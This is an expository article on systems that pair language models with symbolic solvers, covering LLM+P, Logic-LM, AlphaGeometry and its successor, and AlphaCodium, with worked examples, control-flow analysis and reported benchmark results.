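# Fixed and Run-Time-Planned Pipelines That Pair Language Models with Symbolic Solvers

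## What does it mean to pair a language model with a symbolic solver, and who decides the order?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can give a sensible answer to a problem stated in loose, ordinary language, but nothing in how it works guarantees that the answer is right. A symbolic solver is a program that applies exact rules to formal input. Examples include theorem provers, constraint solvers (which look for values that satisfy a list of conditions) and classical planners (which look for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal). Most classical planners are sound, meaning that every plan they return is valid, and complete, meaning that they find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. But they accept only their own notation, so they can't work directly from an email asking for a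 meeting on Monday.

Researchers pair a language model with a symbolic solver so that each does the part the other is bad at. In their survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain that when a model reasons step by step, small errors can accumulate over a long chain. Handing the chain to a solver removes that source of error. Someone or something must still decide when each one acts and what passes between them. In a fixed pipeline, the designers decide this before any problem arrives. The geometry prover AlphaGeometry and the code-writing system AlphaCodium both work this way, and Gong (2026), in *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition*, describes AlphaGeometry's loop as hard-coded. In a planned system, a program, often the language model itself, makes these decisions while the system is running.

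### The simplest arrangement

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) reprints a puzzle from a scheduling benchmark. James and John need a one-hour meeting on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. James is busy from 11:30 to 12:00 and 14:30 to 15:00. John has four appointments, which start at 9:30 (an hour and a half), 11:30 (half an hour), 12:30 (an hour) and 14:30 (two hours).

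The language model goes first and formalises the puzzle, which means that it translates the ordinary wording into the exact language a solver accepts. Let *s* be the start of the meeting in minutes after midnight. A correct formalisation is:

```
s ≥ 540   and   s + 60 ≤ 1020      (working hours)
s + 60 ≤ 570   or   s ≥ 660        (John, 9:30-11:00)
s + 60 ≤ 690   or   s ≥ 720        (both, 11:30-12:00)
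s + 60 ≤ 750   or   s ≥ 810        (John, 12:30-13:30)
s + 60 ≤ 870   or   s ≥ 900        (James, 14:30-15:00)
s + 60 ≤ 870   or   s ≥ 990        (John, 14:30-16:30)
```

The solver then uses only these lines. The meeting cannot end by 9:30, so *s* is at least 660. That rules out ending by 11:30, so *s* is at least 720, and the next line raises the minimum to 810 in the same way. The last line leaves *s* = 810 or *s* ≥ 990, and working hours rule out *s* ≥ 990. The solver returns 810, which the model translates back to Monday, 13:30 to 14:30.

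*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known form of this formalise-solve-translate pattern for planning problems. Liu, Jiang and colleagues presented it as the first framework of its kind, although *Structured, flexible, and robust* (Collins, Wong and colleagues, 2022) had already used a language model to turn block-stacking goals into planner input. Both systems write in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits a problem into a domain file, describing the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, listing the objects, the starting state and the goal. In LLM+P, a human expert writes the domain file and supplies one worked example of a problem with its translation. GPT-4 writes the new problem file, the Fast Downward planner searches for up to 200 seconds, and GPT-4 puts the plan into English.

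On 20 tasks in Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, LLM+P found a shortest plan 90% of the time. GPT-4 alone did so 15% of the time, or 30% counting valid plans that were longer than necessary. In Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and may not step on the painted ones, both scored zero. In LLM+P, GPT-4 had left out facts such as which tiles connect, so the planner received a problem with no solution.

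Liu and colleagues also ran LLM+P without the worked example, and its Blocksworld score fell from 90% to 0%. Removing one part of a system to see what it contributes is called an ablation. It measures the part's value in that system with that model. A newer model might well write good PDDL without the example.

Logic-LM (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a system built for logic puzzles, adds a repair loop. If the solver reports an execution error, the model gets its faulty formalisation, the error message and examples of common mistakes with their remedies, and tries again. The loop ends when the errors stop or the number of revisions reaches a preset limit. If the formal version never runs, the system falls back on chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons in words. With GPT-4 and no repair, Logic-LM beat plain chain-of-thought on four of five datasets, for instance 43% to 35% on analytical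 questions from the US law-school admission test. It did much worse on PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic deduction problems, scoring 83% to chain-of-thought's 99%.

### Errors that survive the solver

A solver's guarantee covers only the formal input it receives, not the model's translation of the problem into that input. Suppose the model omits the line for John's 12:30 appointment. The remaining lines are still valid input, so the solver can return 12:00 without an error message. Pan and colleagues give a real case from a golf puzzle in which Dan finished above Eve. GPT-4 wrote Dan > Eve, but first place was number 1, so the correct line was Dan < Eve. The solver ran normally, and the system chose the wrong answer.

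*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) sorts such mistakes into types, including reversed implications, lost negations, "some" in place of "all", and swapped arguments. In problems with many statements, there are also omissions, inventions and contradictions. Solver messages help little with these unless the mistake makes the problem unsolvable. The ablation of Logic-LM's repair loop is consistent with this. On the law-school questions, the loop raised the share of executable formalisations from 32.6% to 39.8%, while accuracy among those fell from 60.0% to 58.8%.

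Newer models still have this problem. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues inspected 80 formalisations by Qwen3 and GPT-5 and found that most errors of meaning were wrongly stated constraints (95% of them for Qwen3), such as treating a start time as an end time. In 12 of 16 pairings of a dataset with a reasoning model (one that writes out long working before its answer), formalising did worse than letting the model answer directly. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) also reports that model-written programs for combinatorial problems failed most often by producing no solution within 256 seconds, so even a sound and complete solver may be of no practical use on a badly stated problem.

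The model may also try to solve the problem before the solver starts. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models and found that 85% of the written reasoning contained attempts to solve the problem. Usually the program then computed the answer afresh, so the effort was wasted. But 9% of the programs that ran copied some or all of the answer from the reasoning, including any errors. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that merely printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently. So a system can follow the formalise-solve-translate order while the solver contributes nothing. Replacing the puzzle's values with placeholders, and supplying the real values only when the program ran, cut this behaviour by 97% without loss of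 accuracy.

The case for the pairing has also changed since 2023, when Liu and colleagues could assume that language models plan badly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 hard planning tasks already written in PDDL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best classical planner solved 234 within 30 minutes per task. The planners needed one processor core and often only seconds, and they are still clearly better at tasks that require a shortest plan.

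Results for smaller models are more uneven. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning were better at judging whether an action is possible and what follows from it, but barely better at judging which states are reachable, a question that a planner's search can settle. For the strongest models, then, a solver is now less useful for getting an answer at all than for getting one cheaply, getting one that is provably the shortest, or getting one that a checker can trust. That last benefit depends on the formalisation being right.

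### Control flow

Control flow is the rule that decides which component acts next and what it is given. Write *x* for the problem and *t* for the number of steps taken so far. Let *ok* be a yes-or-no flag for whether the last step succeeded, and let *h* be the whole history: the problem, every action so far and every result. Three grades of control flow then look like this:

```
fixed order:         next = F(t, ok)
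routing:             k = R(x),  then  next = F_k(t, ok)
run-time planning:   next = P(h)
```

With a fixed order, the next component depends on the step number and, in some systems, on a flag that marks a failed run. LLM+P uses only the step number. Logic-LM also uses the flag, returning control to the model after a failed run, but that branch is set in advance and is the same for every problem. The content passing through the pipeline still differs from problem to problem.

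Routing adds one decision. A component *R* reads the problem and picks one of several pipelines or solvers, and the order is then fixed. Logic-LM comes close to this because it has four solvers, but people assigned a solver to each dataset by hand.

Under full run-time planning, *P* can choose each step based on anything that has happened so far. If the solver is timing out, for example, *P* might split the problem in two or switch to another solver. Gong describes MCP-Solver as a system that offers a language model several constraint solvers as tools, with the model building up its formalisation through a series of calls.

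A fixed pipeline is formally a special case of a planned system, one in which *P* ignores almost all of *h*. A perfect planner would therefore solve at least as many problems as a fixed order with the same components and the same time, since it could always copy that order. Real planners are imperfect, and a language model planner uses tokens for every decision. Whether planning helps is therefore an empirical question that depends on how good the planner's choices are and how much computation they take.

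The order is also only one of five things that designers can fix, and they can fix each of them separately. The choices that Liu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues made look like this:

| | LLM+P | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Fast Downward | One of four, according to the dataset |
| Formal language | PDDL, with an expert's domain file | One notation for each type of problem |
| Sequence | Formalise, plan, translate back | Formalise, solve, interpret; revise after an error |
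| Information passed | Problem file to the planner, plan to the model | Formal problem to the solver, answer or error message back |
| Stopping rule | A plan, or 200 seconds of search | No more errors, or the revision limit |

The formal language matters because it determines whether the language model or the solver does the searching. In a constraint language such as that of the solver Z3, the model writes the conditions a solution must meet and the solver looks for one. If the formal language is Python, the model has to write the search as well. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues found that models did more of the solving in their written reasoning with Python than with Z3 or PDDL. A system with a fixed order can therefore still change a good deal if one of the other four entries changes. If a planned system beats a fixed one but also has a better solver, the gain is weak evidence that planning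 helps.

The common vocabulary for these designs comes from *Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for the AI company Anthropic in December 2024. It defines workflows as systems in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The programmer Simon Willison welcomed this definition in a short 2024 commentary, also titled *Building effective agents*, where he complains that people use "agent" in many senses and assume that everyone shares theirs.

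Fixed order and routing both count as workflows here, and Anthropic lists routing as a workflow pattern. Run-time planning mostly corresponds to agents, but some workflows also involve planning. In one pattern that Anthropic calls a workflow, a central model decides on the sub-tasks for each problem and hands them to other models, which is already a good part of planning as defined above. Developers also keep some control over agents. Anthropic's guide describes an agent as typically a model using tools in a loop, with feedback from its environment at each step, and notes that developers commonly add a stopping condition such as a maximum number of rounds.

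Stopping rules affect these systems' scores, because a system allowed more attempts will usually solve more problems. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k, so a 20% chance per attempt becomes about 67% over five. If a system instead always solves the same 20% of problems and never solves the rest, its pass@5 stays at 20%. Comparing one system's pass@5 with another's pass@1 mixes the effect of the control flow with the effect of four more attempts. Using pass@k also assumes that something can identify the successful attempt, which is easy where a checker exists and hard where the only check is whether a formalisation matches the English.

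## How does AlphaGeometry alternate between its language model and its deduction engine?

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind released in January 2024, proves theorems in plane geometry. A symbolic solver does all the deduction. A language model has one job, which is to suggest something to add to the figure when the solver gets stuck. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a loop that works like this:

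1. The solver, which they call the deduction engine, derives every fact it can from the problem's premises.
2. If the statement to prove is among those facts, the system writes out the proof and stops.
3. If not, the language model writes one auxiliary construction, meaning a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention but that may make a proof possible.
4. The engine runs again on the enlarged figure and the loop returns to step 2, until it finds a proof or reaches a preset number of rounds.

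The deduction closure is the set of all facts that the engine can derive from given starting facts. Once the engine has found the whole closure, it can derive more only from new starting facts, which in AlphaGeometry come only from a new construction.

People translated the test problems into a small geometry language beforehand, so the language model cannot misstate a theorem the way GPT-4 misstated the golf puzzle for Logic-LM. If the model suggests a useless point, the engine derives true but irrelevant facts, which wastes one run.

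### A proof with one added point

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with a theorem from school geometry: if sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal too. The engine starts from AB = AC, applies its rules and runs out of new facts without reaching the goal. The language model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC. This gives the engine two more facts, that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. On its second run it finds a proof in two steps:

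1. Triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC, and they share AD. So ∠ABD = ∠DCA.
2. D lies on BC, so ∠ABD is the same angle as ∠ABC, and ∠DCA is the same angle as ∠BCA. So ∠ABC = ∠BCA.

### How the engine's rules and its algebra feed each other

The deduction engine combines two methods. One is a deductive database, a fixed list of geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, then so does this one". The engine applies these rules to the points in the figure until they yield nothing new. The other is algebraic reasoning, which Trinh and colleagues added because olympiad proofs constantly add and subtract angles, ratios and distances, and the rules cover such steps poorly.

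The algebra works by writing every equality in the form *a* − *b* = *c* − *d*. For angles, let s(AB) be the direction of line AB, measured as its angle to the horizontal axis, with directions that differ by 180° counting as the same. Then ∠ABC is s(AB) − s(BC). For ratios the engine uses logarithms, so that AB : CD = EF : GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Each equality is a row in a table of coefficients, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, brings out the consequences. Trinh and colleagues give this example:

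```
a − b = b − c
d − c = a − d       gives     a = 1.5d − 0.5e,   b = d,   c = 0.5d + 0.5e
b − c = c − e
```

The useful discovery is *b* = *d*, which follows because the first equation gives *a* + *c* = 2*b* and the second gives *a* + *c* = 2*d*.

In this notation, the end of the isosceles proof is a substitution:

```
s(AB) − s(BD) = s(DC) − s(CA)       from the matching triangles
s(BD) = s(DC) = s(BC)               because B, D and C are on one line
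s(AB) − s(BC) = s(BC) − s(CA)       the goal
```

Here a geometric rule supplies an equation and the algebra finishes the proof. Traffic also runs the other way, as a slightly harder theorem shows. Take a triangle ABC and a point H such that BH is perpendicular to AC, and CH is perpendicular to AB. The goal is to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC. The engine fails on the original figure, and the model adds E, the point where line BH meets AC. The proof then goes as follows:

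1. BE is perpendicular to AC, and CH is perpendicular to AB. Turning two lines by 90° does not change the angle between them, so the angle between AC and AB equals the angle between BE and CH. In other words, ∠BAE = ∠CHE.
2. Triangles ABE and HCE share that angle and both have a right angle at E, so they are similar. Therefore EB : EC = EA : EH.
3. Triangles BEC and AEH have right angles at E between sides in that same ratio, so they are similar as well. Therefore ∠EBC = ∠EAH.
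4. BE is perpendicular to AE, and BC makes the same angle with BE as AH makes with AE. So BC is perpendicular to AH.

Steps 1 and 4 use arithmetic on the directions of lines, while steps 2 and 3 use rules about similar triangles, and each step needs the result of the one before it. AlphaGeometry's engine alternates between the rules and the algebra, passing the results of each to the other, until neither adds a new fact. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on ordinary processors. The result depends only on the premises, so the engine doesn't have to choose during the search which rule to try.

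For each fact, the engine can also trace the smallest set of earlier facts it can find that justifies it. Following these links back from the goal gives the proof without the irrelevant deductions. The system then deletes auxiliary points in every combination and reruns the engine to check whether it can still reach the goal. On one problem from the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the traceback never reached the premise that a certain point is a midpoint. That premise was unnecessary, so AlphaGeometry had proved a more general theorem than the translated problem asked for.

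### How the model learned to propose points

Machine-readable proofs of olympiad geometry are scarce, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training data. They sampled nearly a billion sets of random premises and ran the deduction engine on each. Every fact the engine deduced can serve as a theorem, and traceback finds its proof and the premises the proof needs.

In Trinh and colleagues' example, a random figure contains the points A, B, C and H, along with two others, D and E. The engine derives the theorem that HA is perpendicular to BC, and the traceback shows that the proof uses D and E. But the theorem mentions only H, A, B and C, which can be drawn without D or E. So the program moves D and E from the problem to the start of the proof, as constructions. They call these points the "dependency difference". A model that trains on many such examples learns to write down useful points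 that the problem doesn't mention.

Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* compares the method to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which trained on games against itself. The resemblance is partial because AlphaGeometry finishes training before it starts on the problems it has to solve, and does not learn from its attempts at them.

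The generation took 72 hours on 100,000 processors and produced about 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which 9 million contained an auxiliary construction. None of the test problems appeared in the data. The language model has 151 million parameters, which is small by chatbot standards, and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. It trained from scratch, first on all 100 million examples and then on the 9 million with constructions. Each example was a string containing premises, a conclusion and a proof, all in the geometry language.

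Ablations show that both training stages helped. The full system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 21 without the first stage and 23 without the second. Trinh and colleagues argue that training on pure deduction helps the model, even though it never has to deduce anything itself, because a point is worth adding only if this particular engine can derive something from it. By learning to predict the engine's proofs, the model learns what the engine can derive.

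### The search

A single suggestion is usually not enough, so AlphaGeometry tries many in parallel by beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. Each partial solution is the original figure plus the constructions added so far. For each one, the model generates 32 alternative next constructions, and the engine looks for a proof in each resulting figure. If it finds none, the system keeps the 512 figures that the model scored highest and starts the next round from those. The search stops after 16 rounds if it still has no proof.

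These settings allow 32 proposals in the first round, 1,024 in the second and up to 16,384 in each later round. If every proposal is valid, a problem still unsolved after the last round can use about 230,000 engine runs. Trinh and colleagues ran the engines on a pool of 10,000 processors shared among all 30 problems, and the model on four graphics processors per problem.

The control flow is fixed and depends only on the round number and whether the engine reached the goal. The language model's input is the problem statement and the constructions so far, so it receives none of the facts that a failed run derived, even if that run came within one step of a proof. The ranking of the 512 survivors depends only on the model's scores.

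Much of the search added few solved problems. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems both with the beam cut from 512 to 8 and with the full beam but only two rounds.

### Results on 30 olympiad problems

The test set contains 30 problems from IMO contests since 2000. Trinh and colleagues could express 75% of the IMO's geometry problems in their formal language, excluding combinatorial ones.

| System | Solved, out of 30 |
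|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs in English | 0 |
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine alone (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from human heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The human heuristics are templates that earlier researchers had written. For example, if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, one template extends AO beyond O by the same length. Trinh and colleagues gave this baseline 250 parallel workers for 1.5 hours, to match AlphaGeometry's computing time. GPT-4 received detailed instructions and examples for writing constructions in the right grammar, and it added one problem to the engine's total. A difference of one problem means almost nothing on so small a test. The gap between GPT-4's 15 and AlphaGeometry's 25 is much harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a small model with the right training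 beat a large general-purpose model from 2023 at this task.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGeometry*, puts the average IMO gold medallist's score at 25.9 of these problems. Trinh and colleagues estimated the human figures by rescaling contest marks, so 4 marks out of 7 count as 0.57 of a problem. They also ran the systems on 231 mostly easier problems from textbooks and other contests. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of them and the engine with human heuristics solved 92.2%, so the trained model mattered less on easier problems.

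One of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, so Duan, Liang and colleagues (2026) count 24 in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. On reading the proof of the first problem of IMO 2020, they found that its ninth step assumes that three points, M, N and E, lie on one line, which the proof never establishes. They suggest that mistakes in the implementation may be to blame. A symbolic engine guarantees correct proofs only if its code applies the rules correctly.

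### How far the symbolic side gets without the model

Trinh and colleagues compared AlphaGeometry with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s that gives every point coordinates, turns the premises and the goal into polynomial equations, and works out whether the goal follows. In principle it can decide any theorem of this kind, but it may need enormous amounts of time and memory, and it doesn't produce a readable proof. They reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, with 48 hours allowed for each.

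In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) translated 26 of the 30 problems by hand for an existing implementation of Wu's method. The other four could not be expressed in the program's format. The program solved 15 problems on a laptop, 14 of them in under five seconds each and one in three minutes. On the remaining 11, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

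Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine also succeed on different problems. Running both at once and stopping when either finishes solved 21 problems, including 7 that the engine alone had missed. This purely symbolic pair falls four problems short of AlphaGeometry's published score of 25. Adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry system raised that score to 27, because Wu's method solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had failed. This combination needs no planner or router, since Wu's method succeeds or fails so quickly that trying it on every problem takes little time.

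Duan and colleagues replaced the language model with random choices. They wrote a faster engine, which averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's. They added up to six random constructions to the figure, ran the engine, and repeated this up to 4,096 times. On a single 64-core machine with a limit of 1.5 hours, this solved 24 of the 30 problems (25 in their 2025 preprint). A better-informed version, HAGeo, draws the figure numerically and favours points where geometric features coincide, such as a midpoint that falls on an existing circle. It solved 28, also without a neural network.

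The increase from 14 to 25 solved problems, out of 30, is a poor measure of what the language model learned. Part of it comes simply from adding many points and running the engine many times, and the baseline of 18 was limited by a slow engine and a rigid set of templates.

Harder problems show the differences between the methods more clearly. Duan and colleagues assembled 409 competition problems with difficulty ratings from human solvers. AlphaGeometry solved 43.3% of them, random points 49.9% and HAGeo 64.3%, or 70.2% when HAGeo had four times as many attempts. AlphaGeometry's figure understates the performance of the system that Trinh and colleagues ran, because this test used a reduced search, with a beam of 16, and AlphaGeometry's own slower engine. Random points and HAGeo used the same engine and number of attempts, so the gap of about 14 percentage points between them is the clearest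 measure of how much well-chosen points help. It supports AlphaGeometry's premise that choosing constructions well matters, although HAGeo chose them using a person's rules of thumb.

### What AlphaGeometry2 loosened

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaGeometry, which improves every part of the original. AlphaGeometry2's geometry language covers 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. Its new language model, built on Gemini, was trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems, half of them with auxiliary points. The rewritten deduction engine is over 300 times faster. Its average running time on 25 test problems fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds.

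The new engine can also handle two names for one point, which allows a common proof technique. Suppose lines *a* and *b* cross at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a certain circle. If a direct proof is hard, the model can propose X′, a point where *a* meets the circle. If the engine then proves that X′ lies on *b*, X′ and X must be the same point, because two different lines cross only once. So X lies on the circle. The original engine treated all points as distinct, so it could not conclude that X′ and X were the same.

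Three changes affect how the model and the engine work together.

AlphaGeometry2's language model can propose several auxiliary points in one turn. The original AlphaGeometry allowed only one, so a proof that needed four points took at least four rounds. Chervonyi and colleagues hoped the new model would name all the necessary points at once, but they still had to call it repeatedly, with the earlier points in its input.

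Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove. Some repeat the original one-point search, while others allow several points, search deep with a narrow beam, or search wide for only a few rounds. Another kind makes the model begin its suggestions with different types of statement, such as equal lengths or perpendicular lines, so that it doesn't keep suggesting the same type. When an engine run fails, the system stores the facts that run proved about the original figure in a common database, where nodes in any search can use them. Other searches can therefore use a lemma without adding the extra point that was used to prove it.

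The model also receives some of the engine's deductions, in what Chervonyi and colleagues call an analysis string. Before the model makes a suggestion, its input lists three groups of facts:

- facts that the engine can derive from the premises;
- further facts that it could derive if the goal were true;
- further facts that hold numerically in the diagram but that the engine cannot derive either way.

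For the isosceles triangle, the equality of the two angles would be in the second group. The original model could learn what the engine can do only during training, whereas this one also receives a description of the engine's progress on the current problem. But all three groups are defined from the original premises, so the string doesn't reflect what the engine derived after the latest suggestion.

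After these changes, each node in every search is still one attempt at a construction followed by one engine run. The model and engine workers now run asynchronously, with the model's workers writing nodes to a database and the engine's workers picking them up. People chose the mix of searches in advance, and all the searches run at once. No component selects a deep search to suit a particular problem or moves processors from a stalled search to other searches.

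### What the changes gained

Chervonyi and colleagues tested the system on all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which became 50 after they split some in two. The table also gives scores on the older set of 30.

| System | Of 50 | Of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| New engine alone | 16 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry | 27 | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry2, one search of the original kind | 38 | 28 |
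| AlphaGeometry2, full system | 42 | 30 |
| Average gold medallist | 40.9 | 25.9 |

Most of the improvement came without changing the original search. A broader language, a faster engine and a better model raised the score from 27 to 38. Running several searches that share facts added four more, but sharing may not account for all of that gain, because the full system also used several language models. Chervonyi and colleagues found that models with different training suggested slightly different points and worked better together, although none was better on its own.

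Other measurements show that the model depends on search. Without a search tree, it solved 2 of 26 problems that require constructions when it gave only its most likely answer per call, and 9 when it gave 32 varied samples. After only 250 training steps, one model with the engine and an ordinary beam search solved 27 of the 50 problems, as many as the whole original system. Enlarging a single search beyond a beam of 128 and a depth of four solved no more problems.

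The language model has not replaced the deduction engine. When Chervonyi and colleagues asked it for whole proofs, which it had seen throughout its training, most of the individual steps were valid, or at least correct, but it produced no complete proof. They also tried to automate the translation of problems into the geometry language, which people had done for the original system, by giving Gemini a few dozen worked examples. Gemini formalised 33 of 44 problems. For the isosceles theorem, it has to write one formal line that declares a triangle, sets AB equal to AC, and gives as the goal that the angle between lines BA and BC equals the angle between lines CB and CA.

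At IMO 2024 the system solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds by adding a single, surprising point that created two useful pairs of similar triangles, and the proof received full marks. It also solved 20 of 30 problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but the contest had never used, all from the hardest end of the shortlists.

Eight of the 50 IMO problems remained unsolved. Six could not be stated in the system's formal language because they involve inequalities or a variable number of points. The system attempted the other two and failed. Both call for techniques such as inversion, which maps the figure through a circle and can turn circles into lines, and the engine has no rules for these. In theory the system could solve both without them, but the proofs would be longer and need more added points. Chervonyi and colleagues suggest that breaking such problems into subproblems,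 together with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), might make them solvable. Their loop has no step at which the model could set an intermediate goal for the engine. The model can only add to the figure, and the engine then derives everything it can.

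## How does AlphaCodium order its steps, and what became of its advantage?

AlphaCodium writes programs for coding contests, in which a competitor reads a long description of a task and submits a program that must give the right output for every permitted input. Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman built it at CodiumAI to work with general-purpose language models without further training, and described it in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024). They call the approach "flow engineering" because they worked on the sequence of steps rather than the wording of one prompt.

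AlphaCodium pairs its language model with a code interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Like AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, the interpreter applies exact rules to formal input, but it deduces nothing. To test a program *P* on an input *x* with expected output *y*, AlphaCodium has the interpreter compute *P*(*x*) and compares the result with *y*. Passing ten tests shows only that *P* is right on those ten inputs, out of possibly billions. A failure is stronger evidence, because one failed test proves that *P* is wrong, as long as the test itself is right.

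AlphaCodium is neuro-symbolic only in a weak sense, because the language model does all the reasoning, while the interpreter only runs the code on particular cases and returns the results.

Ridnik and colleagues tested AlphaCodium on CodeContests, a collection that Google DeepMind assembled from competition sites such as Codeforces. Each problem has a description, a few public tests that the system may use, and about 200 private tests that decide whether a submission is correct. In one problem, telephone poles stand at some of the points of a grid. The program has to take the squared distance from every point to its nearest pole and add up the results. The public test is a 3-by-3 grid with poles at two corners:

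```
poles        squared distances
1 0 1            0 1 0
0 0 0            1 2 1        sum = 18
0 0 0            4 5 4
```

### The eight stages

1. **Reflection.** The model restates the problem in bullet points, covering the goal, inputs, outputs, rules and constraints.
2. **Reasoning about the public tests.** The model explains why each test input leads to its output.
3. **Candidate solutions.** The model describes two or three possible solutions in words.
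4. **Ranking.** The model ranks them by correctness, simplicity and robustness. The winner need not be the fastest.
5. **Extra tests.** The model writes six to eight more tests, aimed at cases that the public tests miss, such as large inputs.
6. **First code.** The model turns a candidate into a program, and the interpreter runs it on some of the public and generated tests. This repeats until a program passes or the attempts run out. AlphaCodium keeps the first program that passes, or failing that, the one whose outputs came closest.
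7. **Repair on the public tests.** When the program fails a test, the model receives the error message and tries to fix the code.
8. **Repair on the generated tests.** The same loop continues on the tests from stage 5, with a safeguard called test anchors.

AlphaCodium doesn't use the interpreter in its first five stages, some of which can share a single call to the model. From stage 6 on, what it does next depends on the stage, the test results and the number of attempts left. In stage 6, it also measures how far off a program's answer is if the expected output is a number, and counts the entries that differ if it is a list of strings, rather than recording only pass or fail.

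Ridnik and colleagues ordered the stages from easy to hard so that each stage's output could go into the prompts for later stages. They also tried to delay decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, the ranking in stage 4 gives the top candidate priority in stage 6 but does not exclude the others.

Ridnik and colleagues have AlphaCodium generate tests before code because a test is easier to write than a solution. For the telephone poles, anyone can work out a tiny grid by hand, whereas a correct program has to handle every legal grid quickly enough. Even so, the model quite often wrote tests with wrong expected outputs. Asking it whether a test was correct worked poorly. Giving the tests back and asking the model to write them out again, correcting any mistakes, worked better. They call this step double validation.

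Ridnik and colleagues tried giving the model more information during the repair loop, including the last 50 lines the program had executed, the model's last few failed solutions, and its most recent change to the code. None of these improved results. A run-time planner's advantage is supposed to come from using the history of the work, and this result is a small piece of evidence, from 2023 models, that simply showing a model more of that history may not help.

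### Test anchors

Some generated tests are still wrong after double validation, so when a program fails a generated test, the fault could lie in either the program or the test. Ridnik and colleagues found that when they asked the model which one was wrong, it often answered incorrectly and could then break a correct program.

AlphaCodium uses test anchors so that it doesn't have to decide whether a failed test or the program is wrong. Every public test the program passes becomes an anchor. AlphaCodium then goes through the generated tests one at a time, and any the program passes also become anchors. If the program fails a test, AlphaCodium assumes the program is wrong and asks the model for a repair, but the repaired program must also pass all existing anchors.

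Suppose the program for the telephone poles is correct. It outputs 18 on the public test and passes, so that test becomes an anchor. The next test, generated by the model, is a 2-by-2 grid with a single pole in one corner. The right answer is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but the model counted the diagonal neighbour as one step away and wrote 3 as the expected output. The correct program outputs 4 and fails the test.

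Asked for a repair, the model changes the program so that distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. The new program outputs 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and passes the wrong test. On the public grid, however, it now gives this:

```
0 1 0
1 1 1        sum = 16
4 4 4
```

The anchor requires 18, so AlphaCodium rejects the repair.

Anchors block a bad repair only if they expose its error. If the public test had been a single row of points, both ways of measuring distance would have given the same answer, and the bad repair would have been accepted. An anchor can also be wrong. If the program and a generated test contain the same misunderstanding, the program passes, the test becomes an anchor, and it then blocks the correct repair. This is a real risk because the same model writes both. Sorting the generated tests from easy to hard, as Ridnik and colleagues suggest, should help because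 the program is then more likely to collect several anchors before it reaches the difficult tests.

### Results in January 2024

Ridnik and colleagues compared AlphaCodium with a single well-designed prompt. The table gives pass@5 scores on the validation set (107 problems) and the test set (165 problems).

| Model | Validation, one prompt | Validation, AlphaCodium | Test, one prompt | Test, AlphaCodium |
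|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-33B | 7% | 20% | 12% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 25% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 44% | 12% | 29% |

The score rose by at least two-thirds in every comparison, and with GPT-4 it more than doubled on both sets. On the test set, GPT-4 solved about 48 problems, up from about 20.

AlphaCodium also made 15 to 20 calls to the model per solution, or about 100 for five solutions, compared with five for the single prompt. Ridnik and colleagues did not report a fairer baseline, which would have used the same number of calls for direct attempts, discarded the programs that failed the public tests, and submitted five of the rest.

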